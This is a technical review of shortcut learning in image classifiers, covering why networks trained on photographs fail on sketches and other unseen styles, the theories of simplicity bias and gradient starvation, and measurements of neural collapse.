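# Shortcut learning and weak generalisation of image classifiers to unseen styles

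## Styles, shortcuts and how a classifier represents an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "elephant". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They usually do well on new pictures of the kind they were trained on, but often do much worse when the same objects are depicted in another style. For example, a network trained only on photographs may mislabel a pencil sketch that people easily recognise as a dog. One common explanation is shortcut learning, in which the network has learned to rely on a cue that goes with the right answer in photographs but is missing or misleading in other styles.

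In *PEER pressure*, Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025) trained networks on photographs of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and tested them on sketches of the same classes. With ordinary training, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, labelled 42.02% of the sketches correctly, and a vision transformer, a much newer design, labelled 32.27% correctly. Random guessing would give about 14%, so some of what the networks learned from photographs carried over to sketches, but not much. Accuracy was higher on paintings, at 54.43% for AlexNet and 58.42% for the transformer.

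Training on several styles does not fully prepare a network for a new one. In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017), Li, Yang and colleagues, who assembled these images, compared networks trained and tested on one style with networks trained on the other three styles and tested on that one. Accuracy was 20.2% lower on average when the test style was left out of training.

### Style and content

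Here, an image's content is what it depicts, and its style is how it depicts it, for example as a photograph, sketch, painting or cartoon. Computer vision has an older name, the cross-depiction problem, for the difficulty of separating the two. Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015), in *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, described it as the problem of recognising objects whether they are photographed, painted or drawn. Their example is a train, which people recognise in a colour photograph, as a blur in a Turner painting and as a silhouette on a British road sign, although these images look almost nothing alike. Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, make the same point with a dog photographed by a professional, painted by an amateur or drawn by a child.

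The number of styles depends on how finely they are divided. Li and colleagues treat all painting as one style, while Cai and colleagues built a collection of pictures of people with 43 styles, most of them from a website of paintings. A woodcut may or may not count as an unseen style for a network trained on oil portraits, depending on how styles are divided.

An unseen style is one absent from all the data a model trained on, including the data from pretraining, the earlier and usually much larger round of training that most networks go through before being adapted to a task. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier using features from large pretrained models reached 95.32% on sketches in one configuration, though it was fitted only on photographs, paintings and cartoons. The pretrained models came from the CLIP family, which learns from web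 images and their captions, and the DINO family, which learns from very large image collections without labels. The training images for either family may well include sketches. If they do, only the linear classifier had not trained on sketches, and the high score shows little about unseen styles.

More broadly, a test image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Machine learning researchers usually avoid this on purpose by randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets, so that both come from the same distribution. Below, OOD mostly means images of the same classes in an unseen style.

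### Encoder, final layer and training

A classifier network has two parts, an encoder and a final layer. The encoder $h$ turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The final layer is linear and gives each class $k$ the score $s_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Because the final layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries in feature space, the encoder has to produce feature vectors that such boundaries can separate.

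Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, and even a correct answer produces a small one unless its probability is 1.

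Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the name for ordinary training, which adjusts all the parameters $\theta$ of encoder and final layer to make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

Style does not appear in this formula. Li and colleagues write a version that averages within each style first and then across styles, and remark that with one shared set of parameters "we literally ignore the domain difference" ("domain" is the field's usual term for a body of data with its own character, here a style). If grey skin lowers the average loss on elephants as much as the outline of a trunk does, minimising the loss does not favour the outline.

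Feature vectors cluster by class when those from one class are close together relative to their distance from those of other classes. Training tends to produce this clustering. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small example of a network that tells cats from automobiles and reduces each image to 16 numbers. Before training, the vectors of the two classes are mixed together. After training, they form two visible clumps in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that tries to keep near neighbours close. On that map, the nearest neighbour of a test image has the same label 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for the untrained network. The textbook concludes that training reshaped the whole feature space rather than only the final layer, which seems right.

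The clumps show that an image's class can be determined from its vector, but they don't show that the encoder has captured what makes a cat a cat. Some other property of the images could have produced the clumps. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, so any cue that worked in training would also have worked on them.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the account of shortcut learning that most later work cites. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. A decision rule here is the relation between input and output that the network implements, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

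Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with pictures of a single star or a single moon. In every training picture, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. A small network of three fully connected layers learns the task and does very well on new pictures that keep this arrangement. When position no longer predicts class, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions and not their shapes.

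Position and shape both solve the training task perfectly. Counting white pixels also works, because the moons are smaller than the stars. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a retelling of the original paper for a wider audience by three of its authors, says the example's most important insight is that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape, since position is also a valid solution. People find shape the obvious answer, but nothing in the data favours it.

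Whether a cue becomes a shortcut depends on the network as well as the data. In a fully connected network each pixel has its own weight, so the position rule is simple to implement. The network can give positive weights to pixels in the two star corners and negative weights to those in the two moon corners, then add up the weighted pixels. Recognising a star anywhere in the image requires a more complex computation. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would by design not take this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

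Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they carry:

- Some rules fit only the training set. A network that had memorised each training picture pixel by pixel would be right on all of them and lost on a new one. This is overfitting, and an ordinary test on held-out images exposes it.
- Other rules also pass a test on new images from the same distribution. Position, pixel count and shape all get this far, and no test of this kind can tell them apart, however many images it uses.
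- The intended rule survives a change of conditions as well. Moving the objects around eliminates position, and varying their size eliminates pixel count. Shape remains.

Under the 2020 definition, which this report uses from here on, a shortcut is a rule that works on test images from the same distribution as the training set but fails when conditions change. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for features that work on the training set but already fail on test images from the same distribution. The cue in that paper was the coarse, slowly varying part of the image, and filtering it out raised same-distribution accuracy by up to 10%. In the 2020 scheme, a rule built on such a cue would be closer to overfitting.

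That definition identifies a shortcut by its results, so any classifier that does well on photographs and badly on sketches has, by definition, learned a shortcut. Saying that it failed on sketches because it learned a shortcut therefore explains nothing until someone names the cue and shows that the classifier depends on it. Other definitions include the cause. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), for instance, describes shortcuts as solutions that rely on superficial correlations and satisfy the training objective with the least effort. This is a stronger claim and could be false of a given failure. A network might classify by outline, as intended, and still fail on a sketch because its encoder extracts outlines well from soft photographic edges and poorly from pen strokes. That network would not rely on a superficial correlation, but its accuracy figures might be the same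 as those of one that did.

### What a change of style is not

Several other changes to the test images also lower accuracy, and it is common to discuss them all under the heading of robustness.

A change of style differs from a change of background, image noise or a new class. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, and a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In these cases the background changes but the style does not, since both the training and the test images are photographs. Image noise, such as blur or random speckle, degrades a photograph but leaves the scene the same and its colours and textures roughly in place. A new class causes errors in any style, because a network without a "zebra" output cannot give the right answer for a zebra. The sketch tests above rule this out because all the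 styles share the same seven classes.

A change of style tends to bring other changes. A line drawing usually has no background, so a classifier that relied on grass to find cows would fail on sketches too, and accuracy alone would not show whether the missing cue was fur texture, colour or grass. Colour is a good candidate in the seven-class data. As *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) points out, sketches are the only one of the four styles without colour, so a model that relies on it can still do well on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

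Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They suppose that two groups of hidden features produce an image. One group settles the label (the shape of the aeroplane), and the other has no bearing on it (the colour of the aeroplane, or whether it is flying). Let $z$ be a value of the features that have no bearing on the label, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two distributions; call that set $\mathcal{S}$. The rest, $\mathcal{T}$, occur in both. Then

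$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures how much of the data in each distribution has features that the other lacks. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the relation between features and labels differs between the two distributions, for features that both contain. The square root in its definition gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues estimated them on existing datasets and found that most showed mainly one kind of shift. The dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches showed mainly diversity shift. The standard example of correlation shift is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, in which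 the correlation between colour and label in training is reversed in the test data.

The clearest demonstrations of shortcuts, including the one with stars and moons, break or reverse a correlation between familiar features. An unseen style mostly introduces features that were absent from the training data. Both changes can contribute to the same failure. For example, a network may learn from photographs to associate grey with elephants, then be tested on a sketch that contains no grey. But a demonstration with coloured digits does not establish that classifiers fail on sketches for this reason. The two measures also describe only the data, so they cannot show which cue a particular classifier uses.

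### The chain of claims

According to this explanation, a classifier trained on few styles learns a shortcut that holds within those styles. The shortcut lets the encoder pack each class into a tight, well-separated cluster, which looks like understanding, but it also makes the classifier fail on unseen styles. The evidence offered is often a t-SNE plot in which each class forms a neat, separate cluster.

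Each step could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. To show that few styles lead to a shortcut, an experiment has to vary the styles in the training data, keep everything else fixed, and identify the cue that the classifier comes to rely on. Texture is the best-known candidate. Showing that the shortcut leads to tight clusters requires a comparison with classifiers that do not use it, because a good rule may produce clusters that are just as tight. In the star-and-moon task, an encoder that responded only to position and one that responded only to shape could both send every star to one point and every moon to another. Showing that the tightness itself causes the failure would also require changing how tight the clusters are, without changing the cues behind them, and measuring whether accuracy on unseen styles changes. The plot is evidence about the clusters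 only as far as the flat map preserves the relevant distances.

Researchers disagree on whether tight class clusters indicate good or poor generalisation. *Frequency Decomposition to Tap the Potential of Single Domain for Generalization* (2023) compares two networks trained on photographs and treats the one with tighter, more distant class clusters in its t-SNE plot as better. The plot shows sketches and paintings, styles absent from the training data. A tight cluster of these unseen sketches means that the encoder represents different drawings of a dog similarly, whereas a tight cluster of training photographs means only that it does so for images whose labels it was given.

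## Theory: why training settles on a style-bound cue

In the star-and-moon task, position and shape both fitted every training picture. When a classifier is trained on photographs, many more rules fit the training data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a simple case, in which a linear classifier has more input features than training examples and a flat boundary can separate the classes. Infinitely many weight directions then label all the training data correctly, but only some of them generalise well. Adding photographs eliminates rules that fit by accident, but it never eliminates a rule that holds for photographs in general.

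Each of the remaining solutions can bring the training loss close to zero, so the loss barely distinguishes between them. Which one training reaches depends on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step), the network's design and its starting weights. Theorists call the resulting tendency towards certain solutions an implicit bias. They have described it in at least four ways, and one small example illustrates much of what they found.

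### Two cues and one label

Suppose that each image comes down to two numbers, a texture reading and a shape reading. The label $y$ is $+1$ for an elephant and $-1$ for a dog, and every training photograph has the form

$$x = y\,(3,\,1)$$

Texture and shape both predict the label perfectly, but texture is three times as strong in the input. A linear classifier with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ on texture and shape computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers "elephant" if it is positive. The margin $m$ is the score times the label, which here is $3w_1 + w_2$ for every photograph, and the answer is right whenever $m$ is positive. The classifier can therefore classify every photograph correctly using shape alone, with weights $(0, 1)$, or texture alone, with $(\tfrac13, 0)$. The weights $(1, -2)$ also work, even though they treat shape as evidence for the wrong class.

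With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and a step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,(3,\,1)$$

When the weights start at zero, the first training step therefore gives texture three times the weight of shape. Every later step moves the weights in the same direction, so the ratio never changes.

The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it makes sense to compare solutions at a fixed margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier is trained this way, the direction of its weights converges, very slowly, to that of the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the example it is $(0.3, 0.1)$, with a sum of squares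 of 0.1, compared with 0.11 for texture alone and 1 for shape alone.

In a new style, texture may be absent or reversed. If it is absent, the input for an elephant is $(0, 1)$ and the score falls from 1 to 0.1. The answer is still right, but pencil hatching would flip it if it registered as a texture reading below $-\tfrac13$, which is only a ninth of the strength that texture had in training. If texture is reversed, as in an elephant's outline filled with dog fur, the input is $(-3, 1)$, the score is $-0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$, and the answer is wrong. The shape-only classifier would have scored 1 in training and in both of these cases.

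### Simplicity bias

The two cues above differ in strength but are equally simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studa cues that differ in complexity, defined as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. One piece is enough if low values mean one class and high values the other. A cue whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

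Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one straight cue, one three-band cue and many inputs of pure noise. Both cues determine the label. Gradient descent makes the weight on the straight cue roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the weights on the banded cue, which hardly move from their starting values. Here $d$ is the number of inputs. This happens even when the classes lie much closer together on the straight cue than on the banded one.

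Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive. Scrambling the complex cues had no effect on how the networks ranked the examples, while scrambling the simple cue reduced the ranking to chance. In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. The photographs were not too hard to classify, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

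Networks also relied on a simple cue even when more complex cues allowed higher accuracy. When the data contained a straight cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy and seven-band cues that allowed 100%, the networks reached about 95% on test data. The same networks learned the seven-band cues perfectly once the straight cue was removed.

These results establish a strong bias towards the simpler cue when the experimenters know which cue is simpler. Extending them to real shortcuts requires a further assumption, which Shah and colleagues present as a hypothesis, that spurious cues, which predict the label only because of a coincidence in the data, are also simple. This is plausible for a background colour. I am less confident about the texture of an elephant's skin, which is not obviously a simpler function of the pixels than the elephant's outline.

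### Gradient starvation

A different explanation starts from the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ in the gradient above. It is 0.5 for an example with margin 0, 0.27 at margin 1 and 0.007 at margin 5. Once a network classifies an example confidently, that example has almost no further influence on the weights. If texture alone lets the network classify most photographs confidently, little gradient remains for learning shape.

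*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this, in a setting where frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a theorem. They assume two classes, two weakly coupled features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. This last assumption is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Let $s_1$ be the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

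$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so making one feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the other. The two-cue example behaves the same way. With texture strength $s$, the max-margin weight on shape is $1/(s^2+1)$, which is 1 without texture, 0.5 at strength 1 and 0.1 at strength 3.

A "feature" in the theorem is a mathematical direction computed from the network and the data together, and it may not match anything a person would call texture or shape. But Pezeshki and colleagues also show the effect in an ordinary small network. They shifted two interlocking groups of points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then used only the horizontal position instead of both coordinates. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not make it use the other coordinate again. A penalty on the size of the scores did, because it stops the network from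 becoming so confident on the strong feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, drop the near-linear assumption and analyse a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a method that computes each step from a small batch of examples. The true rule depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither is informative alone. A third input is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. Early in training, the shortcut and the true rule grow at similar rates, but the shortcut has a head start of about $\sqrt{d}$. Later, the shortcut's large margins shrink the gradient for the true rule exponentially. If counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on those where it doesn't, even with enough data to learn the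 true rule if the shortcut were absent.

Counterexamples limit this starvation if the training data contain enough of them. An example that the shortcut gets wrong with margin $-5$ has about 148 times the influence of one that it gets right with margin 5. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this can overcome the simplicity bias in capable models, because the examples that contradict the shortcut dominate the gradient once the shortcut saturates. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations support this in part. With a larger share of counterexamples, some neurons learn the true rule, but others keep the shortcut, and the network never fully loses it. A training set in a single style may have hardly any counterexamples, since elephants in photographs, for example, nearly always have elephant skin.

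### The preference for large margins

Networks can use shortcuts that do not improve prediction on the training distribution. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 300 inputs. One input, the stable cue, always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but is ten times as large. The other 298 inputs are noise. The best possible predictor uses only the stable cue.

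A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such examples labelled all of them correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. When the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of test examples, its accuracy was below 40%.

Training favours the shortcut because it allows smaller weights. A margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the stable cue but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, and the classifier fits those using their noise. Adding up their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives weights that raise the margins of these examples in proportion to $d$, while disturbing the others only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Even with this memorised noise, relying on the shortcut gives a smaller sum of squared weights than relying mainly on the stable cue. Puli and colleagues prove this for a shortcut that is strong enough and wrong on fewer than a tenth of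 the examples, given enough noise inputs. The result does not require more parameters than examples, a condition that earlier work had often blamed for shortcut learning. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) had already proved a related result, that the max-margin classifier still relies considerably on the shortcut if the examples that contradict it can be fitted with much smaller weights than the whole dataset.

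Puli and colleagues propose a loss that pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their model, equal margins force the classifier to use the stable cue alone, but only because the shortcut is wrong on some training examples. In the two-cue example, the weights $(0.3, 0.1)$ already give every photograph a margin of exactly 1, so this loss would change nothing.

Shah and colleagues found nearly the opposite. On their data, a boundary that used all the cues would have had a larger margin, but the networks learned one with a small margin. Both results can be right because they concern different models. Soudry and colleagues' theorem ties gradient descent to the largest margin in linear classifiers and a few restricted deep cases. Shah and colleagues measured distances to the boundary of a nonlinear network, where that guarantee does not apply. If both are right, a preference for large margins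 cannot be the general explanation of shortcuts in deep networks.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the other accounts tend to mix. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the training labels. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. In the two-cue example, texture and shape are equally predictive, but texture is more available.

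Hermann and colleagues measure a network's bias by comparing its reliance on the more available cue with that of a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on an imperfect cue can be optimal. In synthetic data, networks favoured the more available of two equally predictive cues. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available cue even if it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

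Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the class. The network relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. They also trained it to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds. These experiments are closer to the problem of styles than most of the theory, since skin or fur covers much more of a photographed animal than its outline does.

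Their theory finds linear networks unbiased and networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) biased. This does not contradict the worked example, because the theory uses a different measure of bias. It measures how the learned function changes when one cue becomes slightly stronger and the directions that the model learned stay fixed. A linear model has only one such direction here, so the change only rescales its output. With strengths of 3 and 1, their formula for the linear case again gives weights of $(0.3, 0.1)$. For ReLU networks the bias first appears in the ninth derivative, and in an approximation of the kernel, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

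Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose when the shortcut became more predictive. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

### The bias depends on the optimiser

Most of these results concern plain gradient descent or SGD. Adam, a common alternative, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that on a simple two-class problem, a two-layer network learns a straight boundary from one cue when trained by gradient descent, and a bent boundary from two cues when trained by Adam without momentum. They also trained small networks on handwritten digits with a coloured patch that indicated the class. When the patch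 colours were swapped at test time, the networks trained with SGD were 66.6% accurate and those trained with Adam were 86% accurate.

For linear classifiers, Adam tends towards the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. In the two-cue example, this solution is $(0.25, 0.25)$. Without texture the score is 0.25 instead of 0.1, but with texture reversed it is $-0.5$, so the classification is still wrong. Adam's effect also varies with the setting, and in Pezeshki and colleagues' example it did not restore the neglected coordinate.

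Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the test with stacked digits and photographs, now with digits that matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. Refitting only the final layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.04% and 84.66%. So although the classifiers had depended on the digits as a shortcut, their encoders had learned a good deal about the photographs that the original final layer did not use.

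Networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, learn different cues at more even rates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tested it on digits with a misleading pixel and found that SGD did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright. But *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that training with Muon on small batches brings back the tendency to learn stronger features first.

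### What more training styles change

A second style helps if the shortcut behaves differently in it. Suppose we add sketches without texture, $x = y\,(0, 1)$, to the photographs in the worked example. The smallest weights that give both styles a margin of 1 are then $(0, 1)$, so texture gets no weight. Actual training approaches this solution slowly. If half the images are sketches, the first step weights texture over shape by 1.5 to 1. The photographs never reduce the texture weight afterwards, so it only becomes small relative to the shape weight. If the second style instead reverses texture and has as many images as the first, the two styles' effects on the texture weight cancel, and texture gets no weight from the first step on.

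None of this happens if the styles share the shortcut. If realistic oil paintings give the same readings as photographs, the solution stays at $(0.3, 0.1)$ however many paintings there are. Adding a style with weaker texture, $x = y\,(1, 1)$, moves the solution to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which still fails when texture is reversed. Colour is probably a real example of a shared shortcut, since only the sketches lack it in the seven-class data.

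*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for linear models with Gaussian data, that if a spurious cue has the same relation to the label in every training environment (here, style), no amount of data can separate it from the stable cue. If the relation varies, the data needed grow as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much it varies. Halving the variation therefore quadruples the data needed, so a few very different styles can help more than many similar ones.

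The number of styles matters too, because there may be many spurious cues. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) gives an algorithm that knows each image's style and can remove $d_s$ spurious dimensions if

$$(E-1)\,k \ge d_s$$

where $E$ is the number of training styles and $k$ the number of classes. Three styles and seven classes cover at most 14 dimensions. An image encoder produces hundreds or thousands, though nobody knows how many of them are spurious in this sense. Empirical risk minimisation, which ignores style labels, has no such guarantee at all.

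Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of data. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to describe, plus $D$ extra bits for each of $N$ images because its predictions are imperfect, for a total of $L + ND$. A complex robust rule beats a simple shortcut once

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{robust}}}$$

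Styles that break the shortcut raise $D_{\text{shortcut}}$ and make the switch happen earlier. If the shortcut predicts as well as the robust rule throughout the training data, the denominator is zero and the switch never happens, so more photographs would not help.

Their formula also implies that, with very large amounts of data, a network may do best by recognising each training style and applying whatever cue works in it, though that cue may not work in a new style. Marty and colleagues tested both switches on coloured digits with small watermarks, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, before the networks began relying on the watermarks. However, the watermarks were artificial, and the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of cues. Style augmentation, which creates extra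 styles by altering the training images, helps only against cues that it changes, and the same is true of collecting extra styles.

### Small models and several meanings of "simple"

The proofs cover linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer, and networks so wide that they behave almost linearly. They also assume that the cues are already separate inputs. In the worked example, the shape reading stays at exactly 1 for a sketch. A real encoder has to compute that reading from pixels, so the theorems do not cover a classifier that relies on outline but extracts it badly from pen strokes.

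Accounts also differ in what they mean by "simple". Shah and colleagues count straight pieces, while Marty and colleagues use description length, which they estimate from how quickly a network learns the cue. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that experiments in this area use partly artificial images because there is no general definition of a feature. Their own definition applies to networks with one hidden layer. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists further definitions of simplicity, including one based on a feature's position and size in the image, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) states that the notions in use are not equivalent.

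The choice of definition affects what the theory predicts about pictures. Şirin and colleagues use simplicity bias and gradient starvation to explain why networks preferred the coarse cue in their texture images, although the fine detail predicted the label better. In the usual account of photographs and sketches, fine texture is the shortcut and networks neglect the coarser outline. Both cases fit a bias towards whatever is easiest to learn, but none of the definitions lets us predict whether that will be an elephant's skin or its outline.

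## Measurements of feature clusters: why each class packs tightly and what that implies

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone which cue a classifier will learn from photographs, but they can measure the feature vectors a trained encoder gives its training images. These vectors are usually nearly the same for all images of one class. Most of the measurements use only photographs, so drawing conclusions about other styles requires some care.

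### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of convolutional network on seven standard image collections. These ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training continued long after the networks had learned to classify essentially every training image correctly. During this late phase four changes took place together, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse:

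- The feature vectors of the training images in each class converge on their class mean. This is variability collapse.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which is the widest equal spacing possible. Two classes end up opposite each other, and seven classes end up about 100 degrees apart.
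- The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
- The network comes to predict whichever class has the nearest mean.

The last two changes follow mathematically from the first two if the final layer is the best one for the given features, judged by either squared error or maximum margin. Only variability collapse describes how tightly each class packs, and most later work concentrates on it.

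The within-to-between ratio puts a number on it. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean feature vector of class $k$ and $\mu$ the average of the $K$ class means. Over $n$ training images, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \mu_k-\mu\rVert^2}$$

The numerator of $R$ is the average squared distance of an image from its own class mean, and the denominator is the average squared distance of the class means from their centre. Doubling every feature vector leaves $R$ unchanged. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses this version. Papyan and colleagues instead compute $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/K$ from the covariance matrices within and between classes, which counts within-class spread only along directions in which the class means differ.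 The two versions give different numbers for the same features, so values from papers that use different versions are not directly comparable.

### Two tight clusters and a failed sketch

Suppose an encoder produces just two features and has trained on photographs of dogs and elephants. The dog photographs have mean $(4, 0)$, the elephant photographs have mean $(-4, 0)$, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in each coordinate. The average squared distance from the class mean is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. Each class mean lies at a squared distance of 16 from the centre, so

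$$R = \frac{0.08}{16} = 0.005$$

(Papyan and colleagues' version gives 0.00125.) The final layer outputs "dog" when the first coordinate is positive. Both class means are 20 standard deviations from that boundary, so the layer misclassifies practically no photographs.

Now suppose that in sketches of both animals the first coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It is then positive for 84% of the sketches of each animal, so the classifier gets 84% of the dog sketches right and 84% of the elephant sketches wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is $(84\% + 16\%)/2 = 50\%$, the same as guessing. The training ratio is still 0.005, because it is calculated without the sketches. It would also be 0.005 if the encoder placed every sketch in the same place as the photographs of that animal and the classifier made no mistakes.

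The second coordinate determines whether a new final layer could classify the sketches correctly. If it averages 1 for dog sketches and $-1$ for elephant sketches, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a new final layer that uses this coordinate would classify nearly every sketch correctly. The original final layer does not use it because it has the same distribution for both animals in photographs. If it also has the same distribution for both animals in sketches, independently of the first coordinate, no final layer can do better than chance. Measurements of the photographs' features would be the same in both cases.

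People who treat tight clusters as a sign of trouble may be making any of three claims. The first is that training produces tight clusters whichever cue the network uses. The second is that tight clusters indicate that the encoder has discarded information needed to classify images in an unseen style. The third is that tightness itself causes the failure on unseen styles. The example is compatible with the first claim and shows that the other two need evidence beyond the training ratio.

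### Tightness as a by-product of training

Since the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, training keeps increasing the margins even after every training image is classified correctly. It can do this by moving the class means apart, which increases the denominator of $R$.

Uneven margins also give a higher average loss than even margins with the same mean. Two dog photographs with margins of 1 and 3 have losses of 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. If both had a margin of 2, the average would be 0.127. This holds in general because the loss is a convex function of the scores and the scores are linear in the features. For a fixed final layer, moving every feature vector of a class to the class mean never raises the average loss, and it lowers the loss if the images had different margins.

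Simplicity bias may affect whether the network learns elephant skin or the outline of a trunk, but, as with the stars and moons, training pushes the features of each class closer together whichever cue they measure.

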